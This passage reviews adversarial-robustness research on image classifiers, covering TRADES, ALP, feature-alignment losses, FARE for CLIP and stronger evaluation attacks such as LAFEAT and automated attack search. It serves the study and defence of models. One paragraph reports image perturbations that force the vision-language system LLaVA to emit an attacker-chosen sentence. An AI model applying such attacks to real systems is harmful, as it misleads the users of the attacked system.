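TRADES, a defence from January 2019, is the best evidence that a pairing loss can help. It trains a network to give each image and its perturbed copy similar output probabilities. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.43% under 1,000 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack lowered this only to 53.08%. Like the released ALP model, which lost almost all its accuracy on ImageNet, TRADES adds a pairing term to a classification loss on clean images. That form of loss alone therefore cannot explain why ALP collapsed.

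### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The *robust error* is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong somewhere within the budget. Some of these images it gets wrong even without an attack, and their share is the *natural error*. The others it gets right, but they lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across, and their share is the *boundary error*. The two groups do not overlap, so

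$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The TRADES network classified 84.92% of clean images correctly, a natural error of 15.1%, and AutoAttack showed that its boundary error was at least 31.8%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, had a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of at least 43.1%. TRADES therefore misclassified about two more clean images in every hundred, but AutoAttack could push about eleven fewer across the boundary.

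Zhang and colleagues used a toy problem to show that reducing natural error can increase robust error. The inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between neighbouring intervals of length $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly has no natural error, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and since no attack can change its answer, its robust error is also 50%. Photographs need not have this structure. People still recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 images, so a classifier could in principle have low natural and robust error.

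### The TRADES loss and its inner attack

With two classes, a classifier can produce a single score $f(x)$ and use its sign as the answer. The product $f(x)f(x')$ is then negative exactly when the clean and perturbed images get different answers. Zhang and colleagues penalise this with a function $\phi$, such as the hinge loss $\phi(a) = \max(0, 1-a)$, and prove a bound on the robust error. For the hinge loss it is

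$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \big(R_\phi - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

Here $R_\phi$ is the average classification loss on clean images, the asterisks mark the lowest values any classifier could reach, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The bound holds because every image an attacker can push across the boundary adds at least 1 to the last average.

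They tested the bound on MNIST by training networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3. The left side was about 0.006 and the right side exceeded it by 0.006 to 0.007, so the bound was roughly twice the measured error. They took the small absolute gap as evidence that the bound is tight. They also estimated the maximum with 20-step PGD, so the true maximum could be higher.

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with a multi-class loss and called the extension a heuristic. As later papers usually write it, TRADES solves

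$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the vector of output probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the weight of the pairing term. The two-class penalty cannot be lowered by shrinking the scores, because a product near zero still costs about 1. The divergence can, since it is zero whenever the network gives every class the same probability. Only the classification loss discourages that.

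A small enough divergence would still guarantee robustness. If the correct class leads every other class by at least $g$ in probability on a clean image, an attack must change the probabilities by at least $g$ in total to change the decision. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least half the square of this total change, and so at least $g^2/2$. If the largest divergence that any perturbation within the budget can cause is below this threshold, no such perturbation can change the decision. For example, with two classes at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the lead is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.32. PGD gives only a lower bound on the largest divergence, so training with TRADES does not provide this guarantee.

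The inner attack maximises the pairing term without using the label. It starts from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about a quarter of one colour level, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, so a colour value can reach the edge of its permitted range in five steps.

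A larger $\beta$ gives more robustness and less clean accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and then to 50.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then to 81.7%.

### How TRADES held up

The main network used $\beta = 6$. Its accuracy was 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000, whereas running the attack for longer had destroyed the released ALP model's robustness. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% with AutoAttack, 3.4 points below the 1,000-step result. Adversarially trained networks lost a similar amount in the same tests.

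Some of the original evaluation was much less informative. Accuracy was still 81.2% under a Carlini–Wagner attack and 81.6% under an attack with a different optimiser, L-BFGS, so both attacks had barely worked. The method also won the defence track of a 2018 Tiny ImageNet competition with about 2,000 submissions. The winning network required perturbations 11.41% larger on average than the runner-up did, which is encouraging on a harder dataset. However, attackers saw only the predicted labels, so the result provides little evidence about white-box robustness.

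Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with an earlier method that pairs each image with a copy containing Gaussian noise, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0.15%. The earlier method differs from theirs in more than one respect, but the result is consistent with the poor performance of random perturbations in other defences. A pairing loss needs an attack to find the images on which the outputs differ most.

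### Why ALP collapsed and TRADES did not

| | Released ALP model | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | Clean images | Clean images |
| Pairing loss | Distance between logits | Divergence between probabilities |
| Goal of the inner attack | A chosen wrong class | The largest pairing loss |
| Dataset | ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | CIFAR-10 |
| Budget | 16/255 | 0.031, or 7.9/255 |
| Accuracy under a long untargeted attack | 0.1% | 56.43% |

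Engstrom and colleagues objected that ALP's classification loss left out perturbed images, which made the omission a plausible cause of the collapse. TRADES leaves them out too, which suggests that the omission alone was not the cause. It may still do harm in combination with something else, because perturbed images then influence training only through the pairing loss, which has to be measured at the right images.

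ALP's targeted inner attack may miss those images. Suppose that a clean image has logits (3, 1, 0), the first class is correct, and the budget allows two perturbed copies:

| Perturbed logits | Classifier's answer | Probability of the third class | Squared logit distance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1.5) | Correct | 0.31 | 3.25 | 0.29 |
| (1, 2, 0) | Wrong | 0.09 | 5 | 0.81 |

An attack aimed at the third class selects the first copy, so the copy that fools the classifier is never used in training. An attack that maximises the pairing loss selects the second copy with either distance.

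Maximising the pairing loss can favour images that the classifier gets right, both in training and in tests of a finished defence. If the clean image has probabilities (0.9, 0.1), with the correct class first, a copy with (0.999, 0.001) has a divergence of 0.37, the same as a copy with (0.5, 0.5). In training, though, the attack at least finds pairs whose outputs differ, which the loss is meant to prevent.

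The most likely explanation for ALP's failure is that it combined a targeted inner attack with a classification loss on clean images only. Targeting alone does not explain the collapse, because Xie and colleagues also used a targeted inner attack and their ImageNet networks stayed fairly robust. But they computed the classification loss on perturbed images, so those images could influence training without a pairing loss.

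The squared distance between logits is a less likely cause of ALP's failure. LBGAT, a defence from 2021, trains one network on clean images and penalises the squared distance between its clean logits and a second network's logits on perturbed images. The second network has no classification loss of its own. Waseda, Chang and Echizen trained five such networks on CIFAR-10 for *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024). The networks averaged 52.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the accuracy of TRADES. A squared distance between logits can therefore support real robustness, but LBGAT does not reproduce ALP exactly because it takes its clean logits from a separate network.

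The dataset and the budget may also matter. Mosbach and colleagues found that ALP with a clean classification loss kept some accuracy on CIFAR-10 but almost none on Tiny ImageNet. A direct test would train the same ImageNet network twice with ALP's loss, once using a targeted inner attack and once using the inner attack from TRADES. None of the 2018 and 2019 experiments described here made that comparison.

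### The divergence as a squared distance

The divergence in TRADES is more closely related to ALP's squared distance than it looks. Write $z$ and $p$ for the logits and probabilities of the clean image, and $z'$ and $p'$ for those of the perturbed one. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$ has the same gradients as

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} p_j\,p_k\,\big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_j p_j \log p'_j,$$

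as long as the squared term can change only the clean logits and the last term only the perturbed ones. The probabilities $p_j$ act as constants throughout.

The squared term compares the gaps between classes, so, unlike ALP's distance, it ignores a shift that is the same for every class. The last term is an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the perturbed image, with the clean image's probabilities as labels.

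Because of the weights $p_j p_k$, the pull on the clean logits depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, the weight is 0.24 when the correct class has a clean probability of 0.6, and 0.0099 when that probability is 0.99. TRADES therefore leaves a confident clean prediction almost fixed and mainly moves the perturbed image's prediction towards it. ALP's squared distance pulls on the clean logits equally hard at any confidence. Summers and Dinneen had identified that pull, which reduces the correct class's lead on clean images, as the main new effect of ALP.

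Cui and colleagues changed the divergence in two ways. They let the squared term change the perturbed logits as well, and they replaced each image's probabilities in the weights with the average for its class. The second change is meant to stop one badly misjudged image from misdirecting training. They tested both changes on CIFAR-100, starting from a strengthened version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training and gradually raises the attack budget.

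| Pairing loss, CIFAR-100 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, unchanged | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared term changes both sets of logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Class averages in the weights as well | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The decoupled form performed like the original, as the theorem predicts. Letting the squared term act on both images raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points, and adding the class averages raised it by another 1.5. The class averages also accounted for nearly all of the gain on clean images.

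### Why aligned features can hurt classification

Waseda and colleagues studied pairing terms that compare hidden features. They started with a loss that combines classification terms for the clean and perturbed images with a penalty on the distance between the two images' features. The gradient of that distance moves the perturbed image's features towards the clean ones, which should remove the effect of the attack, but it also moves the clean features towards the perturbed ones, which may spoil information that the classifier needs.

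They looked for such damage in the gradients. Two losses conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, because a small step that lowers one raises the other. In their experiments, the penalty conflicted with the classification loss for over 40% of the network's parameters. The conflict became strong when they kept only the part of the penalty that moves the clean features, and largely disappeared when they kept only the part that moves the perturbed features.

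The one-sided version treats the clean features as a constant, an operation called a *stop-gradient*:

$$D\big(h(x'),\, \mathrm{sg}(h(x))\big).$$

The forward calculation is the same as before, but training can lower the distance only by changing how the network responds to the perturbed image. (The two images still share most of their weights, so the clean features can change indirectly.)

One-sided alignment alone did not help much. Waseda and colleagues found a second problem in *batch normalisation*, a common type of layer that rescales activations using their mean and variance. Clean and perturbed images have different statistics, so a layer that processes both uses mixed statistics that fit neither. The researchers trained separate normalisation layers for each kind of image and used only the layers for perturbed images at test time. The table shows the effect of each change on CIFAR-10.

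| Feature pairing | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 82.93% | 46.50% | 86.25% | 41.17% |
| One-sided | 82.47% | 45.21% | 86.60% | 42.04% |
| Two-sided, separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 87.13% | 47.31% |
| One-sided, separate normalisation | 85.51% | 49.30% | 88.27% | 47.98% |

On the ResNet-18, one-sided alignment removed most of the measured conflict but lowered accuracy under attack by 1.3 points. On the larger network, separate normalisation alone accounted for 6.1 of the 6.8 points gained. Gradient conflict therefore seems to have harmed robustness less than shared normalisation did. One-sided alignment helped clean accuracy more consistently once normalisation was separate. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 62.4% to 67.0% and left accuracy under attack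 almost unchanged.

Waseda and colleagues switched a trained network to its normalisation layers for clean images and left all the other weights the same. Its clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.8%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.1% to 2.0%.

The full method, AR-AT, also adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the perturbed ones, applies the penalty at several layers, and automatically adjusts the balance between the two classification losses. On a ResNet-18 it reached 87.8% accuracy on clean images and 49.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.3% and 48.5% for the paper's TRADES network. On a WideResNet-34-10 it was 6.6 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images but one point less accurate under attack, at 50.8%. Averaging the weights over training raised AR-AT's accuracy under attack to 54.0%, but the TRADES result did not use weight averaging.

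A version of TRADES with the same stop-gradient and separate normalisation had a clean accuracy of 85.62%, up from 81.25%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed (48.54% to 48.58%). This version also added a classification loss on perturbed images, which may account for part of the gain.

Their measurements also show that the closeness of two feature vectors reveals little by itself. The table gives the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial features in the layer before the logits. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

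| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Cosine similarity | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided feature pairing | 0.9985 | 46.50% |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 48.54% |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 49.02% |
| Adversarial training | 0.9423 | 42.42% |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 48.85% |

The network whose clean and adversarial features were by far the most similar was less robust than three of the other four, while LBGAT had the least similar features but was almost the most robust. A similarity near 1 can mean that attacks barely change the features, but it can also mean that the network gives all images similar features. Waseda and colleagues found signs of the second when they plotted the two-sided network's clean features, which separated the classes less well than AR-AT's.

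### Aligning the embeddings of CLIP

Pairing has a different use in CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into vectors in the same space. These vectors, called *embeddings*, are the encoder's final features. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. It can do this even for classes it wasn't trained to recognise, which is called *zero-shot* classification. But attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduce its accuracy to almost zero.

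One way to make the image encoder robust is adversarial training on ImageNet, with the similarities to the thousand class phrases as logits. This method, TeCoA, ties the encoder to those particular classes and can distort its embeddings for everything else. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method without labels or text, called FARE. It starts with a copy of the encoder, $\phi$, and trains it to match the original, $\phi_0$, even under attack:

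$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2\Big].$$

This is a pairing loss with no classification term. As in TRADES, the inner attack maximises the pairing term. The target comes from a frozen network, so the alignment is fully one-sided and the clean features cannot drift towards the perturbed ones. Shrinking the new encoder's features would not lower the loss either, because the frozen network's features keep their size. A low loss also keeps the new encoder's output on clean images close to the old one's, so other systems can use the new encoder without retraining.

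Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if an embedding moves by a distance $r$ from the original $\phi_0(x)$, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most $2r/\lVert\phi_0(x)\rVert$. The lead of one class over another can change by at most twice that amount. If the original encoder gives the correct class a similarity 0.1 higher than any other, the decision cannot change as long as the embedding moves by less than 2.5% of its original length. They state the result for clean images, but the same argument applies to perturbed ones if the limit on $r$ holds for every perturbation within the budget.

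They trained with ten-step PGD for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They tested with only AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD, running each for 100 steps. AutoAttack's other attacks had added nothing on robust CIFAR-10 models, but nobody had established this for CLIP encoders. The table shows the encoders trained at 4/255, with zero-shot results averaged over 13 datasets.

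| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA was clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels were used to train it. On other datasets, FARE was as robust as TeCoA to attacks at 4/255, more robust at 2/255, and about seven points more accurate on clean images. When both were trained at 2/255, FARE's clean accuracy was again seven points higher, but its accuracy under attacks at 4/255 was 6.5 points lower. So pairing alone can make an encoder fairly robust, but labels still help on the classes they cover.

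Schlarmann and colleagues also put the encoders into LLaVA, a system that passes CLIP's features to a language model to answer questions about pictures. They used 10,000 steps of Auto-PGD at 4/255 to try to make it produce an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded on all 150 attempts with the original encoder and on none with FARE. They stress that the number of steps matters, because an attack of 500 steps was much less successful. Forcing an exact sentence is also harder than just making the answer wrong. Attacks with that easier goal lowered accuracy with FARE from 68.3% to 30.5% on a standard set of questions, at the same budget.

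*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes FARE as a way to avoid TeCoA's overfitting and proposes QT-AFT, which returns to using text to guide the adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder. The aim is to improve zero-shot robustness beyond what either TeCoA or FARE achieved.

### What pairing contributes to the best scores

In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is 75.28% at a perturbation bound of 8/255, about 22 points above the original TRADES network. RobustBench bases its scores on AutoAttack but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

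Most of the progress since 2019 seems to have come from more training images and larger networks. Cui and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they trained with their improved divergence both with and without extra images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results alongside those of other methods they list. All use a perturbation limit of 8/255 except the original TRADES network, which used 0.031.

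| Method | Network | Extra images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 56.17% |
| Improved divergence | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 57.09% |
| DM-AT | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.31% |
| Improved divergence | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.75% |

With the improved divergence, adding 20 million generated images came with a gain of 10.7 points, even though the network had fewer layers. When both methods used generated images, the improved divergence was only 0.4 points ahead of DM-AT. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Training with and without generated images differed by 7.3 points, and the two methods differed by 0.4 points.

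Extra images can make up for a small network. An 18-layer ResNet trained with 100 million synthetic images kept 58.50%, according to an older copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website. The TRADES network of similar size that Waseda and colleagues trained without extra images kept 48.54%. Pairing may partly explain why such data works so well, since the pairing term in TRADES needs no labels and can use any image, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2019.

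The effect of network size is harder to isolate. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a short third-party list, gives 71.1% and 70.7% for two WideResNet-70-16 networks from 2023, which are much deeper and wider than the WideResNet-28-10. These results are about three points above the best in the table, but the amount of generated data may also have differed.

None of these comparisons shows what would happen without a pairing loss. Under AutoAttack, TRADES scored 9.0 points higher than the original network of Mądry and colleagues. When Waseda and colleagues trained networks with both methods, the lead was 5.5 points on a WideResNet-34-10 and 6.1 on a ResNet-18. Even these figures may overstate the advantage of TRADES, because the results of plain adversarial training depend heavily on when training stops. Cui and colleagues list 53.42% for a network that Rice and colleagues trained in 2020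 with plain adversarial training, stopping before it overfitted. That network was twice as wide as the TRADES one, so the comparison is not exact, but it leaves open the possibility that much of the advantage of TRADES came from better training rather than pairing.

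## Attacks through hidden layers and automated attack design, 2019 to 2026

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, and all four use only the classifier's outputs. A network could withstand AutoAttack and still fail against an attack that uses its hidden layers or one built for that network. Researchers have tried both kinds of attack since 2019. On TRADES and similar forms of adversarial training, the new attacks lowered accuracy by at most about 0.2 points more than AutoAttack did. They lowered it much further on some defences that use detectors, random components or unusual layers.

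### Fragile hidden layers

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, divided adversarially trained networks at a hidden layer. The lower part $h_i$ turns an image into features, and the upper part $g_i$ turns those features into logits. They then used PGD to search for a small change $\delta$ to the features such that $g_i(h_i(x)+\delta)$ gives the wrong class. To set a budget for $\delta$, they measured the largest change that an ordinary attack on the image caused in any single feature, and averaged it over the test images.

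The upper parts were less accurate under this attack than the whole network was when the image was attacked. Their accuracy generally fell as the dividing point moved deeper, then recovered somewhat near the output. Kumari and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers of these networks were still highly vulnerable.

This attack is more powerful than a real attack on the image, because it can produce features that no allowed image would produce. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features, and an attack on the image changes one of them by 1 and the rest by 0.1. The attack on the features may then change all 1,000 by 1, the largest of those changes, so it can move them nearly ten times as far in Euclidean distance. A network can therefore be robust even if its upper part is fragile, provided that the lower part keeps the features away from values that fool the upper part.

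The Latent Attack, from the same paper, tests whether an attacker can reach that region by changing the image. It repeatedly finds a change to the features that raises the upper part's loss, then alters the image, within the usual budget, to bring its features as close as possible to the changed ones. It left 47.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.41% for ten-step PGD, and 22.87% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.01%. The only visible gain was on MNIST, where it left 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100-step PGD. The fragile layers therefore gave very little extra help to an attacker who had to submit an actual image.

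They were more useful in training. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained network on a weighted sum of two classification losses, one on perturbed images and one on perturbed features at a chosen layer:

$$\omega\,L\big(g_i(h_i(x')),\,y\big) + (1-\omega)\,L\big(g_i(h_i(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after two epochs of fine-tuning, at a budget of 8/255.

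| Fine-tuning method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.27% | 47.12% | 46.19% |
| Random noise on the features | 87.31% | 46.99% | 46.41% |
| PGD on the features | 87.80% | 53.84% | 53.04% |

A one-step attack on the features gave a much lower figure, 48.83%. As with pairing losses, the benefit depended on an inner attack strong enough to find damaging changes.

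This is the "Kumari et al." network in Croce and Hein's tests, where AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from the reported 53.04%, which is the 100-step result above, to 49.12%. The network was still 5.1 points ahead of the one Mądry and colleagues trained, so it kept most of its advantage. However, the ResNet-50 mentioned earlier, which used plain adversarial training, did about as well, at 49.25%.

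### LAFEAT

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) fitted a small classifier to the features of an intermediate layer and ran PGD on that classifier's loss, ignoring the network's own output. They tried this on seven defences with high reported accuracy under PGD, including feature scattering and the prototype conformity loss. Images made to fool a classifier on an early layer often fooled the whole network too. Yu and colleagues inferred that a loss can be flat at the output while the hidden features still change sharply.

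Their full attack combines the two sets of logits. It first trains a linear classifier on the averaged features of each block of layers, with the network itself frozen. It then selects one block, usually the second to last, although for the prototype conformity network the sixth from last worked best. At each step, the attack computes the network's logits $z$ and margin $m$, and the hidden classifier's logits $z_l$ and margin $m_l$, and raises the cross-entropy of the mixture

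$$(1-\beta)\,\frac{z}{m} + \beta\,\frac{z_l}{m_l}.$$

Dividing by the margin prevents the vanishing gradients that large logits cause. Logits of (200, 0) become (1, 0), so the wrong class has a probability of 0.27 instead of practically zero. (The attack has to treat the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the correct class would always lead by exactly 1, and no step could reduce that lead.)

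The hidden classifier plays no part in the network's answer, so an attack that only raised its loss might not change that answer. To limit this problem, LAFEAT sets $\beta$ to zero whenever the image already fools the hidden classifier. It also tries several values of $\beta$ for each image. The step size starts at twice the budget and falls steadily to zero. A stronger form of the attack also targets each wrong class in turn.

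The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The standard version of LAFEAT uses 100 steps and six values of $\beta$, and needs at most 6,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. The long version uses 1,000 steps and ten values, and may need 100,000.

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | LAFEAT, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% | 52.94% |
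| Feature scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% | 35.94% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% | 35.14% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% | 0.21% |
| Prototype conformity | 19.42% | 0.28% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

LAFEAT was stronger than AutoAttack on every model in the comparison, but its gains were largest on models whose robustness AutoAttack had already shown to be seriously overestimated. Even the long version of LAFEAT lowered the accuracy of TRADES by only 0.14 points more than AutoAttack did.

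It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the hidden features. *LAFEAT* switched four parts of its attack on and off in tests on 14 defences: the hidden features, the new loss, the shrinking step size and the targeting of each class. Adding the hidden features always lowered average accuracy more than adding any other part. But on a plain adversarially trained network, they made almost no difference. The untargeted attack left 41.21% accuracy without them and 41.05% with them, while PGD left 47.06%.

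Yu and colleagues also tried to make the hidden layers robust by attaching classifiers to them during adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose from 79.56% to 83.53%, but accuracy under the full untargeted attack rose only from 41.05% to 41.26%. Sampling error could explain this 0.21-point difference, which is much smaller than the gain from perturbing the features directly. The comparison of defences omits the network that Kumari and colleagues trained, which would have been the most interesting to attack through its hidden layers.

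### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can also go wrong because of how the two logits in the margin loss interact. The gradient of that loss is the sum of two terms:

$$\nabla_x (z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y).$$

If the two terms of the margin loss point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one. Ma and colleagues found this imbalance in feature scattering and illustrate it with a single-number input. Suppose moving right lowers the correct logit by 3 per unit and the wrong logit by 1. The margin loss rises by 2 per unit, so the attack moves right. But the correct logit may soon level off there, while farther to the left the wrong logit may climb steeply enough to overtake it. The attack then ends on the right, where the input is still classified correctly.

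Their Margin Decomposition attack starts by following one term alone. At step $k$ of restart $r$, it maximises

$$\ell = \begin{cases} z_{\max} & k < 20,\ r \text{ even} \\ -z_y & k < 20,\ r \text{ odd} \\ z_{\max} - z_y & 20 \le k \le 100. \end{cases}$$

The first stage moves the image to a point from which the full margin loss may guide the attack better. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and shrinks to zero. On the adversarial interpolation network, reversing the two stages reduced the attack's success rate from 45.18% to 43.17%, slightly below the rate for the first stage alone.

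Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On six of them, the attack lowered accuracy over two points further than the best of four earlier untargeted attacks. The table shows those six, followed by TRADES and standard adversarial training. The last column gives results for an ensemble that replaces two of AutoAttack's components with untargeted and targeted versions of Margin Decomposition.

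| Defence | Best earlier single attack | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack | New ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial training | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.19% | 33.84% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 50.85% | 45.07% | 36.46% | 36.55% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 44.73% | 39.39% | 36.61% | 36.48% |
| Feature scattering | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.65% | 36.25% |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 46.39% | 43.82% | 41.51% | 41.34% |
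| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 17.32% | 16.55% | 16.51% |
| TRADES | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.54% | 52.51% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% | 44.45% |

The new attack is better than other single untargeted attacks, but AutoAttack had already found most of the weaknesses it finds. The ensemble's largest gain over AutoAttack is 0.40 points, on feature scattering, and it is slightly weaker than AutoAttack on adversarial interpolation. Targeting every wrong class avoids much of the imbalance because it gives the attack several different directions to follow.

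Imbalanced gradients matter more for evaluators who rely on the usual warning signs, because the four defences at the top of the table passed all five of the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had proposed. On feature scattering, for example, PGD did better than a one-step attack, attacks with an unlimited budget always succeeded, and random sampling found no adversarial examples in 100,000 samples around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed.

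Restarts did not solve the problem either. They had broken the MNIST networks that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit squeezing, but feature scattering still had 64.1% accuracy after 100 restarts of a 400-step attack. Nearly every run goes astray when the direction it follows is unhelpful across most of the allowed region.

SPSA had seemed to confirm the high PGD accuracy of feature scattering because both attacks followed the same misleading loss. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA their two-stage loss, its success rate on the feature-scattering network rose from 28.2% to 45.6%. Agreement between a white-box and a black-box attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness if both maximise the same function.

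Three of the six susceptible defences use label smoothing, the cause discussed earlier. Ma and colleagues can only conjecture about the other three. Max-margin and sensible adversarial training both stop perturbing an image once it reaches a set point, which may even out the wrong classes much as label smoothing does. JARN-AT1 trains the input gradients to resemble natural images, which may suppress the gradients of the wrong classes.

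### Automatic searches for an attack

Researchers designed each of these attacks after diagnosing a particular weakness. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen case studies that this work "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated every defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues replied in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) that most adaptive attacks reuse familiar parts, and that a program can search for the right combination.

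Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, chooses from three sets of parts:

- Eight basic attacks, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, with settings such as the number of steps and restarts.
- Changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with a usable approximation.
- Loss functions, targeted or untargeted, computed from logits or probabilities. One option matches the logits of an image from another class.

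The search first looks for a change to the network that makes it easier to attack, comparing the options using Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. It uses a statistical model of the earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. It then looks for a second attack to use on the images that survived the first, and then a third. It always checks the resulting images on the original network, so changing the network during the search cannot produce false successes.

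Yao and colleagues ran the tool on 24 defences. On ten of them, it found adversarial examples for 3.0% to 50.8% more of the test images than AutoAttack did. On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the difference was less than 0.1 points. The most informative cases are those where the tool can be compared with an attack designed by hand.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Automatic search | Attack designed by hand |
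|---|---|---|---|
| Activation that keeps only the largest outputs, with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector based on added noise and attack steps | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Detector with its designers' own adaptive attack | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| Feature scattering | 36.74% | 37.11% | — |

In the first case, Yao and colleagues removed the method behind the 0.16% result from the search to see whether the tool could find a substitute, and it found one nearly as good. On the first detector, the automatic search lacked the line search that Tramèr and colleagues had used, and it stopped at 3.07%. On the other detector, a sequence of eight automatically chosen attacks was stronger than the designers' own. The 50.8-point gain over AutoAttack also comes from this case.

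The results suggest that an automated search can replace much of the trial and error in choosing losses, step sizes and layers, but it can only recombine parts that people have supplied. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that inventing new kinds of attack still takes experts. The search did slightly worse than AutoAttack on feature scattering, the only defence in the table that matches features, so it revealed no further weakness there.

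Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated a narrower task, choosing a good fixed set of attacks. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty set $A$ and repeatedly adds the attack $a$, run for $t$ steps, with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(A \oplus \langle a,t\rangle) - Q(A)}{t},$$

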